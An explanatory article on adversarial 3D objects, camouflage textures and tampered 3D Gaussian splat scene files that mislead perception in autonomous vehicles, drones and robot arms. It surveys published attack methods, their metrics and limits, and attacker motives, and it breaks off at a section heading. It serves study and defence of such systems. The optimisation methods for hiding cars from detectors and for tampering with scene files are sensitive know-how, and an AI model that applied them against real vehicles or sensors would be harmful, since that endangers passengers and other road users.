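# Adversarial 3D Objects and Scenes That Mislead the Perception of Autonomous Systems

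## What is an adversarial 3D asset, and which systems could it mislead?

An adversarial 3D asset is a digital model of an object or scene whose shape, surface or colours someone has altered so that an automated perception system misreads it. The system may miss the object, give it the wrong label or put it in the wrong place. A person usually still sees a car, a traffic cone or a pedestrian, though its colours sometimes look odd. The term "adversarial" comes from machine learning. It applies here because someone searched for an alteration that would cause the error, whereas fog and glare cause errors by accident.

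Such a model can do harm in two ways. Someone can print or paint it as a physical object and leave it where a vehicle, drone or robot will encounter it. It can also remain a file and end up in a simulator, a map or a perception system's training data.

### From sensor to steering

Most of the research concerns self-driving cars. Tracing how such a car's system processes an ordinary object helps show where an altered one could do damage. Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a parked car.

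The taxi's cameras capture the parked car's colour and texture, but a flat image gives only indirect evidence of distance. LiDAR measures distance directly by firing laser pulses and timing their return. As the beam sweeps round, the returns form a cloud of 3D points, as Guesmi and Shafique explain in *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR. Radar also measures speed and works well in rain and snow. Waymo (2024), the American robotaxi company, announced a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars. When it put that system into driverless operation, Waymo (2026) described the sensors as backups for one another, with LiDAR and radar filling in where weather limits a camera's view. At this point, the taxi has recorded the parked car only as a patch of pixels in a few images and a cluster of points on the side that faces the taxi.

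A detector then searches this data for objects and gives each one a box, a class (such as "car") and a confidence score. Combining data from several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. Many recent detectors are bird's-eye-view (BEV) models, which merge several camera views, often with LiDAR, into one map seen from above. Some also use earlier sensor data. One detector that Cui, Tan and colleagues attack in *AdvMTO* (2026) combines the current LiDAR sweep with nine earlier ones, so an object missed in the current sweep may still show up in data from half a second ago.

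A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, which gives the parked car a single identity and a speed of about zero. A prediction module forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds. The planner picks a path around the parked car, and the control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this chain of separate modules as the dominant design of the past two decades.

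The modules pass on only a position, a velocity and a few similar figures. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which proposes a more tightly integrated system, points out that errors build up from stage to stage as a result, and that existing modular systems have no practical way to stop them in real time. If the detector fails to report the parked car for long enough, the planner has no other record of it.

Some vehicles no longer work this way. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's driver-assistance software replaced the whole chain, from camera input to vehicle controls, with a single neural network in 2024, and Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design, in which engineers train a model end to end but the model still produces explicit objects, and a separate layer checks each planned trajectory. These differences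 affect how to read the evidence, because most attacks in the literature try to make an object's bounding box disappear, and an attacker facing a system that doesn't act on such boxes would have to change the driving itself.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) explain in *FlyTrap* that most drones that follow a person rely on a camera and a tracker that draws a box around one chosen target. The flight controller keeps the box centred and at a constant size, using size as a stand-in for distance. When the box shrinks, the controller treats the target as moving away and flies the drone closer. An attacker can therefore mislead the drone by making the box the wrong size, without hiding anything from it.

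Robot arms increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements directly, so there is no detector to fool here either. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tex3D* that even a simple task spans hundreds of frames, so a misleading surface has to keep working while the arm moves. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a sphere with an optimised surface in the robot's view and cut the average task success of two such models by 31.2% to 39.9%.

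### How a computer stores an object

The most common format is the mesh, a surface made of connected triangles. Chen and colleagues write it as $(V, F, T)$, where $V$ is a list of corner points, $F$ lists which corners form each triangle, and $T$ is the texture, an image wrapped over the triangles to give them colour. Editing $T$ changes only what a camera records, while editing $V$ changes the object's shape and therefore the LiDAR data too. Software simulates a LiDAR scan of a mesh by calculating where each laser ray first strikes a triangle.

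A point cloud is even simpler, a list of positions with no surface between them. LiDAR produces point clouds, and they can also be used to store objects. A point cloud has no colour information unless each point includes it.

The third format, 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), stores a scene as a great many small coloured blobs. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, give the density of one blob at a point $\mathbf{x}$ as

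$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{x}-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\mu)\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the blob's centre and $\Sigma$ sets how far it stretches in each direction. Each blob also has an opacity and a colour. To draw a picture, the software flattens the blobs onto the image plane and blends them by opacity. To build a scene, it starts from ordinary photographs and adjusts all these numbers until its own pictures match them. The results look close to photographic and render fast, which is why developers of driving simulators have taken an interest.

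A blob's colour depends on the viewing direction. The file stores the colour as coefficients for spherical harmonics, a set of smooth functions of direction, so that it can represent effects such as car paint glinting from some angles. Lou and colleagues found that this dependence causes a problem when designing a physical pattern, because the optimiser can give a surface one pattern seen from the left and another seen from the right, which ordinary paint cannot do. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) exploited the same dependence in files that never leave the computer, hiding misleading content that appears only from chosen directions.

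Blobs also have no clear surface. Cui and colleagues instead used flat discs, each facing a definite direction, to generate camera images and LiDAR returns from the same object.

### Why a small change can flip the output

Guesmi and Shafique credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples, by showing that image changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify the image.

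In a toy example, a "network" multiplies each of an image's 150,000 colour values by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight is 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. Each colour value is then changed by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which hardly anyone would see. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the total moves by about 0.004. If each change has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the total moves by 1.5, nearly 400 times as far.

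Many real networks behave almost linearly over such short distances, although they are not linear overall. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) credits Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with attributing the weakness to this linear behaviour. In a real network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It gives the rate at which the output changes with each input value, and so shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

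An attacker who alters a single image sets its pixels directly, but one who makes a 3D object controls only the object, and the pixels also depend on the camera's position and the lighting. A patch of surface that fills a thousand pixels from nearby may fill ten from across the street, distorted by perspective and lit differently. Early adversarial images often stopped working after minor changes of this kind, so it was reasonable at the time to think that real systems were safe.

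In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) optimised a single texture over many rendered viewpoints and 3D-printed a turtle that a standard image classifier labelled "rifle", a target they had picked at random. In 100 photographs from varied angles, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave it another wrong label 16 times and identified it correctly twice. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, it gave the target label 59 times, another wrong label 31 times and the correct label ten times. It had correctly classified unaltered prints of both objects every time. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls this perhaps the first adversarial texture on a complex 3D shape to work from different viewing angles in the real world.

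The 3D objects needed changes about a hundred times larger than flat images did, by the team's measure of colour difference. The turtle was also a fairly easy test by today's standards, since a classifier only has to name the main object in a picture, while a detector has to search a whole street scene.

Viewing angle is still a problem. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) generated 3D pedestrians that both a camera detector and a camera-LiDAR detector missed 64.0% of the time, averaged over four orientations. The rate fell to 30.5% when the team stopped penalising uneven results across the orientations during optimisation.

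### How researchers score an attack

To judge any result, readers first need to know how much the attacker knew about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including its gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and can either query the model repeatedly and observe its outputs, or optimise against a substitute model and hope that the effect carries over, which is called transfer. Li and colleagues tried both. They used only the boxes and scores that their two detectors returned, and the camera detector missed the resulting pedestrians in 68.0% of trials. A different camera detector, not used in the optimisation, missed them in 57.6%.

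Whether a detector misses an object can depend on the confidence threshold its operator sets. The detector generates many candidate boxes and discards those whose confidence falls below that threshold. In one test in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), a detector found nothing in an altered image at a threshold of 0.50, but at 0.25 it still found the objects, though inaccurately.

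A surviving box must also be in the right place. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Many studies require an IoU of at least 0.5. This is stricter than it sounds, because shifting one of two identical boxes sideways by a third of its width already lowers their IoU to 0.5. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, that is an error of about 17 centimetres.

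Average precision (AP) combines a detector's precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold changes.

A fall in AP can exaggerate the danger. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which AP drops almost to zero even though the detector still finds at least part of every person. It splits a person into several small boxes or draws a box around only the upper body, and none of these boxes passes the IoU test. A car would presumably still brake. Cao and colleagues therefore count a pedestrian as hidden only when no predicted box touches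 them.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attack causes the intended error, but studies differ in which cases they count. Li and colleagues count every trial, although their camera-LiDAR detector missed 20% of pedestrians even without adversarial optimisation, perhaps partly because of a strict 3D IoU test. Cui and colleagues count only the placements at which the detector found the unaltered object. The table applies both rules to Li and colleagues' results, scaled to 100 trials, and assumes that the detector still misses the same 20 pedestrians under attack.

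| Pedestrian | Missed | ASR over all 100 trials | ASR over the 80 found at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| Edited at random | 35 | 35% | 19% |
| Optimised | 96 | 96% | 95% |

The choice of rule hardly changes the result for the strong attack but nearly doubles it for the weak one. Under the first rule, even an unaltered pedestrian counts as a successful attack one time in five.

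The numerator can vary too. The turtle's ASR is 82% if only "rifle" counts and 98% if any wrong label does. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ASR to mean the relative fall in AP rather than a count of objects, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.40 gives an ASR of 50%. A figure for the unaltered object is the best protection against these inconsistencies. Hull and colleagues report that their detector missed the car from 30 of the 110 viewpoints at which it looked entirely normal, so an ASR that counted every miss would have started at 27%.

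## Who might misuse such assets, and what would they need?

How much an attacker must know about the target depends partly on whether they want the system to miss an object, mislabel it or misjudge its position.

Attackers usually aim to hide an object. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial camouflage, a texture that covers most of an object and is optimised to mislead a detector, to try to make BEV models miss a whole car. A wrong label can do as much damage, since a car won't stop at a stop sign that its system takes for a clock. In practice the two aims overlap. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tampers with 3DGS scenes, counts an attack as successful whether the detector misses the car or labels it as something else.

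A subtler error is to perceive an object in the wrong position. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a camouflage that makes a car seem to drift into the path of a passing autonomous vehicle. The illusion depends on a believable track, so the detector must still detect the car at a normal size and with normal confidence. A defence that looks for missing objects would therefore not catch the attack.

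This aim also requires the most detailed knowledge of the target. The patterns mostly failed on detectors other than the one they were optimised for, which Ju and colleagues attribute to differences in how each model turns images into positions. Lyu and colleagues' camouflage, by contrast, carried over to other models. This difference is plausible because a detector can miss a car in many ways, while shifting the car's bounding box a set distance in a set direction depends on the workings of one particular model.

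### A physical object on the street

Both camouflage teams do the difficult work offline, with full access to a detector. A company's own detector is normally secret, so a real attacker would need a leak, an insider or a good substitute. In their black-box setting, Lyu and colleagues assume only that the target builds BEV features, the internal map on which such models base their output. Their test was easier than this suggests, because the detection models they treated as black boxes were all other versions of BEVFormer, the model they had optimised against. They also tested models that only mark which areas of the map contain vehicles, and those did have different designs.

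Ju and colleagues state that their attacker needs no knowledge of the tracking, prediction or planning modules. But their method runs prediction and planning software to find the most dangerous direction in which to push the box, so the attacker needs at least a plausible substitute for those modules. For the rarer traffic situations, they also optimised and tested each pattern on the same recordings, which assumes the attacker knows in advance how the victim will approach.

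The attacker must also control a vehicle or other surface that the victim will pass. Computing power is a minor obstacle, because Lyu and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor. Neither team's attacker tampers with the victim's sensors or software. The object sends no signal, and nobody has to stay with it once it is in place.

A defender cannot inspect the object beforehand but can respond in three other ways. The developer can protect and harden the model before release. The vehicle can run a consistency check, raising an alarm when two estimates that should agree, such as the camera's and the LiDAR's, do not. Afterwards, someone can find the object and remove it. Tests on a detector alone leave out the vehicle's own safeguards. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues criticize the field in general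 because researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models form part of larger systems.

### A file that a developer downloads

Websites offer 3DGS scenes for download, often without the photographs used to build them. The attacker in *ComplicitSplat* takes such a scene, alters how a car in it looks from chosen angles and passes the scene on. The attacker needs no knowledge of any detector, because an image generator repaints the car as grass or road, which would also mislead a person looking from the same angle. The process took about 36 minutes per scene on one data-centre processor.

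Getting a developer to use the file is probably harder than making it. Hull and colleagues assume that a developer's software takes in the altered scene. An attacker might need a popular listing, a hijacked account or a job at a supplier to make that happen. The risk therefore depends on how many developers build on strangers' scenes instead of their own recordings.

Attackers can also interfere earlier. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, by Hull and colleagues, describes two attacks with very different requirements: CLOAK requires control of only the images used to build the scene, while DAGGER requires the ability to edit the finished scene directly and full access to the detector. *AdvSplat*, by Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), targets newer software that builds a scene from a few pictures in one pass instead of fitting each scene separately. Because a neural network builds the scene,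 slight changes to the input pictures can corrupt the result.

| Work | Error sought | Knowledge of the target model | What the attacker controls | Where the team tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Vehicle missed | Full access, or only that it uses BEV features | A vehicle's surface | Simulator; images of a full-size car |
| Ju and colleagues | Vehicle in the wrong place | Full access to the detector, or to a substitute | A vehicle's surface | Recorded drives with the pattern added digitally |
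| Hull and colleagues, CLOAK | Object missed or mislabelled from chosen angles | None | Images used to build the scene | Digital scene |
| Hull and colleagues, DAGGER | Object mislabelled | Full access | The finished scene file | Digital scene |
| Hull and colleagues, *ComplicitSplat* | Object missed or mislabelled from chosen angles | None | A downloaded scene file | Digital scenes, some built from photographs of real objects |

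The last three rows concern harm that occurs within a computer. *ComplicitSplat* explicitly does not address whether the effect would survive if someone printed the altered object and photographed it again.

Defenders have more time to examine a downloaded file than an object on the street. At download, a developer can check where the file came from and whether it has a valid cryptographic signature. Raff, Benaroch and Farris note in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that a 2022 survey of training-data attacks overlooked signatures, which are an old technique. A signature proves only that the file has not changed since it was signed, so it doesn't protect the developer if the attacker signed the file or the signer had already received a tampered copy. The developer can also view each object from all sides before using the scene, or filter the images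 and rebuild the scene from them. Finally, the developer can test the detector on real recordings unrelated to the file.

### Motives and victims

The most serious motive is to cause a crash. Guesmi and Shafique write that attacks on LiDAR could have consequences ranging from a false warning to loss of life. The victims could include passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars. An attacker driving a car that other vehicles fail to detect would also be in danger, so this motive better fits a parked car or an abandoned object.

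Forcing a vehicle to brake is a lesser aim. Ju and colleagues suggest someone might do this to create a hazard or to stop an autonomous vehicle from overtaking. It seems unlikely that anyone would obtain a detector and wrap a car just to avoid being overtaken. A grudge against robotaxis is a more believable motive. Sudden braking endangers passengers and anyone following close behind, and passengers can be trapped in a stopped taxi. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reported on an act of vandalism that left a Waymo passenger "helpless and in grave danger".

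Corrupting a safety test would require a tampered file. A rival might want a system to fail, while a supplier or employee under pressure might want it to pass, for example by making difficult objects in a test scene easier to recognise. A false failure would directly harm the developer. A false pass would harm road users who later meet a vehicle with an undiscovered fault, and they would have little chance of tracing the harm back to a scene file. No such case is known, and the 2022 survey that Raff and colleagues discuss identified no real-life example of an attack through training data.

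### Would a traffic cone do the job?

Much of this seems like unnecessary effort for an attacker who could knock over a stop sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised this objection, and added that an attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another one. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued more broadly that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics, and that security staff have set their priorities accordingly.

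In a recent Denver case that fits the objection, a man pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of driverless taxis, hems them in with traffic cones and throws eggs at them (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Police attribute about 30 incidents since September to him (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). The taxis stay put because they recognise the cones correctly and treat the area as closed, so a better detector would not have helped.

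The number of published attacks is a poor measure of the danger. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that a university team can show a system is vulnerable, whereas building and maintaining a production-quality defence is often a job for industry. The literature therefore leans towards attacks, whether or not anyone uses them.

Raff and colleagues turn the objection into a calculation. Suppose an ordinary model is right a fraction $A$ of the time, and a hardened model is less accurate by $z$. A fraction $p$ of all predictions are under attack. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error under attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the hardened model errs no more often under attack than at other times. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

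$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm that hardening prevents, and the right side is the harm from the extra everyday mistakes it causes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z = Ap$. In the paper's example, if a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its predictions are under attack, a hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

Attacks on vehicles are surely much rarer than that. If one prediction in a million were under attack, the acceptable loss of accuracy would be about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. But errors under attack are unlikely to be only as harmful as ordinary ones, because most missed detections on the road do no harm, while an attacker chooses the place where a miss matters. If an error under attack did a thousand times as much harm, the acceptable loss would rise to about a tenth of a percentage point.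 The conclusion depends heavily on the attack rate $p$ and the relative harm, and nobody knows either well. $p$ could also rise once attackers learn that a system is undefended. Raff and colleagues still recommend some defense, preferably through changes to the system around the model where those are cheaper.

The usual reply to the objection is that a patterned object is more discreet than a bag over a sign, because it is passive, may pass for decoration and doesn't reveal who made it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* partly accepts this reply, because a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it.

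Anyone who uses a camouflaged car risks being traced through its registration plate. In Denver the man's name was still unknown in late November, but the Corolla's registration had already led to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. A fixed pattern also affects any vulnerable vehicle that passes. *SLAP* (2020) argues that a patch on a stop sign would therefore arouse suspicion as car after car failed to stop, and could not target one chosen victim. The argument favors the paper's own proposal, a projector that someone can switch on and off, but it is sound, because a robotaxi company could notice several of its cars making the same mistake at the same spot.

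The object may not look innocent, either. Both camouflage teams favour smooth colour changes in their patterns, but the result can still look very strange on a car. Crude sabotage may also carry less legal risk than the reply implies. The Denver district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage, although it was still looking for a legal way to stop the man.

Attackers have a much stronger reason to tamper subtly with scene files than with physical objects, where something as simple as a traffic cone can do the same job. A tampered scene can look normal from most angles and be shared among many users, and the person who altered it may never come near the victim. Deleting or visibly damaging the file would only prompt the developer to replace it.

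### Hiding from surveillance

Some people want these patterns for privacy. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes Bill Swearingen, a security researcher who designs them for clothing and car wraps. Flock is an American company whose cameras read licence plates. According to *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026), as opposition to the company grew, people tried methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns to keep their movements out of its network.

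Drivers who want to evade plate readers have a serious case. The readers record passing cars whether or not the police suspect the driver, and avoiding them may mean giving up driving. DeFlockILM, a local campaign, objects to "warrantless AI surveillance" in *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI*. The pseudonymous blogger Weekend Editor complains of "travel dossiers on more or less everybody" in *Surveillance Fashion, for Cars* (2026). A pattern on one's own car leaves the camera intact and takes nothing from other drivers. It can also show the public how easily the system makes mistakes, which matters if the police act on its output.

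But plates also let people identify a car after a theft or a hit-and-run, and a driver who evades the cameras for good reasons uses the same method as one who has fled a crash. A full-body wrap also poses a safety problem, whatever the driver's motives, because it is visible to every camera on the road, including the one that triggers emergency braking in the car behind. A pattern that hides a car from a surveillance detector might hide it from that system too. Transfer between models is unreliable, so this may never happen, but the wrap's owner cannot assume that it won't.

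Altering only the plate would largely avoid that danger, since a car doesn't need to read a plate to brake for the vehicle ahead. However, Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) warned that such a sticker could lead to jail in Florida. Designers of full-body wraps could address much of the safety worry by testing their patterns against driver-assistance systems as well as surveillance cameras, and withdrawing any that make the car harder for other vehicles to detect.

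## How can a surface pattern hide a vehicle from cameras at many angles?

A driverless car passing a parked vehicle films it from many distances and angles, perhaps in low sun. To hide the vehicle, a single texture has to keep the detector's score low in nearly all of those images. Researchers search for such a texture by rendering the vehicle thousands of times and adjusting the colours slightly after each batch. In simulators, this now works very well against older detectors. In an October 2026 paper, one team put such a texture on a full-size car, and detectors missed the car in about half of the cases where they had found it with normal paint.

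### One texture, thousands of pictures

Athalye and colleagues made their turtle with the same method, expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises one pattern for its average effect over many viewpoints and conditions. Lou and colleagues write the objective for a vehicle in roughly this form:

$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\Big[L\big(F(R(T,c)+B)\big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the texture and $c$ is one viewing condition, a combination of camera angle, distance and lighting from a set $\mathcal{C}$. $R(T,c)$ is the picture of the car under that condition, $B$ is the background and $F$ is the detector. $L$ measures how confidently the detector finds the car, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. The software estimates this average from a few conditions at a time. It renders the car under each, changes the texture slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and then draws new conditions.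 With a different $L$, the same method can serve other aims, such as making a car seem to drift into another vehicle's path.

To know which direction lowers the score, the software needs a gradient for the texture, and the texture affects the detector only through the finished picture $I$. The gradient therefore has two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial T}$$

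An attacker with white-box access can compute the first factor from the detector. The second factor is how much each pixel changes when a spot on the texture changes colour, which ordinary game engines don't compute. They also assign each pixel entirely to one triangle, which causes abrupt jumps at edges and seams. Differentiable rendering supplies the second factor. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a renderer that makes these assignments gradual, so that a pixel near an edge counts as partly car and partly road.

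CAMOU, the first camouflage attack on vehicle detectors in a 3D simulator, came before such renderers were available. It trained a second neural network to imitate the rendering and detection together, and took its gradients from that network. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits pictures of vehicles instead of using a 3D model. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out geometry, material and changes of viewpoint. The attack also works less well on pictures taken from ground level, where a car's cameras are.

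Most teams take their backgrounds from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They render the camouflaged car separately and paste it into the simulator's picture. If the pasted car doesn't match the light, shadow and fog of the scene around it, the optimiser fits the pattern to slightly unrealistic images. Much of the work described below aims to fix this.

### A low average can conceal one bad view

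Suppose an attacker wants to hide a car from three views, and the detector reports anything that scores at least 0.5. The search has produced two candidate patterns.

| Pattern | Front | Rear | Side | Average | Views in which the detector reports the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |

Pattern A has the lower average, so the EOT objective would select it. But the detector still reports the car from the side, and one clear detection may be enough for an approaching vehicle. Pattern B has a higher average, but the detector misses the car from all three views, though only by a small margin. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.35, the detector would find the car from all three views with pattern B and still from only one with pattern A.

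Patterns on real cars also fail from some views, and these tend to be the same views whatever the pattern. Lou and colleagues plotted the results of three earlier EOT attacks by camera angle and found that all three failed at similar angles. Liu and colleagues found that most earlier methods were much less successful when the camera viewed the car's side from ground level. They attribute this largely to the bare surface visible from there. Plain EOT samples easy and hard views alike, so the many easy views outweigh the few hard ones, and the search can settle on a pattern like A.

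R-PGA, the method that Lou and colleagues published in March 2026, keeps a running difficulty score $s_i$ for each condition and draws the difficult conditions more often:

$$P(c_i)=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly difficulty counts. At $\tau=1$, the side view would make up 53% of the draws for pattern A instead of 33%. Lou and colleagues prove that drawing conditions this way amounts to minimising a different objective:

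$$J=\tau\log\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$$

The exponential magnifies large scores, so one bad view raises the result more than it would in an average. At $\tau=1$, pattern A scores 1.54 and pattern B scores 1.50, so B is slightly better. At $\tau=0.1$, the scores are 0.90 and 0.51, which is close to comparing only the worst view of each. The proof requires difficulty scores for the current texture, but R-PGA uses running averages that include earlier textures, so the match is approximate in practice. This approach saves computation, because finding the true worst condition at every step would require a long search.

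The other change is that R-PGA stores the colour of the paint separately from the light that falls on it. R-PGA builds its car from photographs or simulator pictures as a 3DGS model, and an ordinary 3DGS model mixes the two. This mixing causes the patterns that change with the viewing direction, which no real paint can reproduce, and it is a problem even from a single direction. For a matte surface, a camera records roughly the albedo, the share of light the surface reflects, multiplied by the incoming light. A recorded value of 0.3 could come from an albedo of 0.6 in light of strength 0.5, or from an albedo of 0.3 in light of strength 1. Only the albedo can be painted on a car, so R-PGA lets the optimiser change only that. It can then render the same surface under many kinds of light, while an image-generating model adjusts the background to match.

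Both changes strengthened the attack in the team's simulator. Across six detectors, AP for the normally painted car averaged 0.61, and R-PGA reduced it to 0.068. AP fell only to 0.126 without the separation of colour and light, and to 0.097 without the focus on hard conditions. These figures are also averages, so they don't show how much the changes helped at the worst views, although the team's plots of the score across camera angles are flatter than those for earlier methods.

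The six detectors are fairly old, however. The one that R-PGA optimised against, YOLOv3, dates from 2018. Lou and colleagues also tried two general-purpose vision models, and there AP fell from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP. The paper presents this as compromising even the most advanced systems, which seems generous when the models kept about four fifths and seven tenths of their AP. (The same table gives the earlier attacks' YOLOv3 scores under different names from the paper's main table, so the comparison with those attacks on DINO and GLIP is best left alone.)

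A texture optimised against one detector partly exploits that detector's quirks. Liu and colleagues optimised theirs against four dissimilar detectors at once, after measuring how far the models' gradients disagreed. In simulation, the texture succeeded in 82% of cases against convolutional detectors outside the four and in 80% against transformer-based ones. They count a success whenever the confidence score drops below 50%, so the detector may still have produced a box. Adding a fifth model barely improved the results.

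### The earlier camouflages, and a re-test

The first designs to use a differentiable renderer covered only part of the car, typically the roof, bonnet and doors. In *FCA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) extended the texture to the whole body except the glass, tyres and lights, so that part of it would be visible from any camera angle. They optimised the texture against YOLOv3, but it also worked against the newer YOLOv5, which correctly detected the car in simulator pictures 92% of the time in normal paint and 32% in camouflage.

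FCA's renderer used its own light source and could not reproduce the lighting of the scene, so the detector still found the car when Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, applied the FCA texture inside Unreal Engine 4, the game engine beneath CARLA. The same group's earlier attack, DTA (2022), used a neural network to add shadows and reflections to the rendered car, but it applied a repeating pattern with a simple projection that was inaccurate on curved panels. ACTIVE instead projected the pattern from three directions. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, credits this change with making complex shapes possible. Because the projection doesn't depend on one car's texture layout, Suryanto and colleagues could optimise a single pattern on five car models and test it on five others. They also suppressed the detector's score for every class,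 because a car relabelled as a truck would still be detected as an obstacle.

*RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) combined FCA's precise fitting of the texture to the car with DTA's use of a network to add the scene's light and weather. It optimised the texture over 16 combinations of sun height and fog density and reported an improvement of around 10% on the best previous method. A follow-up, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), improved the attack by a further 9% or so by adding more weather conditions and camera positions and simulating the paint more realistically. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) addressed the conflicting changes that different views require in the texture, but it still optimised against YOLOv3 and tested in CARLA.

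Almost all of these figures come from the people who designed the attack. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) provide a rare outside check in *ALLUDE*. They put the published CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA textures on an Audi e-tron in a newer version of Unreal Engine and ran DETR, a detector that none of the three teams had optimised against. They also tested two controls, normal paint and random noise, and their own texture, optimised against DETR from a single fixed viewpoint. The table shows some of their AP scores, where a lower score means the car is better hidden.

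| Texture | Fixed camera, noon | Fixed camera, dusk | Fixed camera, night | Camera flies over | Camera circles closely | Camera circles widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Optimised from one viewpoint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

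At dusk and at night, random noise hid the car about as well as any optimised texture, so FCA's perfect scores there are almost no evidence that its optimisation helped. DETR apparently already struggles to detect a strange-looking car in poor light. When the camera flew over the car or circled it closely, FCA did worse than noise. RAUCA did better. It was the only one of the three published textures that worked at noon, and it clearly beat noise on the wide circle, but its advantage was only about a tenth of a point on the other two moving paths.

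The texture that Phute and colleagues optimised from a single viewpoint hid the car completely from the fixed camera in all nine kinds of weather they tried, but mostly stopped working once the camera moved. This failure shows why EOT averages over viewpoints. In a separate experiment, they optimised new textures for ten kinds of object, each matched to its own camera path. The textures succeeded in 78% of the scenes with a fixed, raised camera and in 20% of those with a flyover.

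The re-test used only one detector and one car. Many of its scores are exactly 0 or 1 because a fixed camera films nearly the same picture in every frame, so each of those scores is closer to a single trial than to an average. Even so, the re-test gives good reason to distrust any camouflage result that lacks a random-pattern control.

### Hiding a car from six cameras at once

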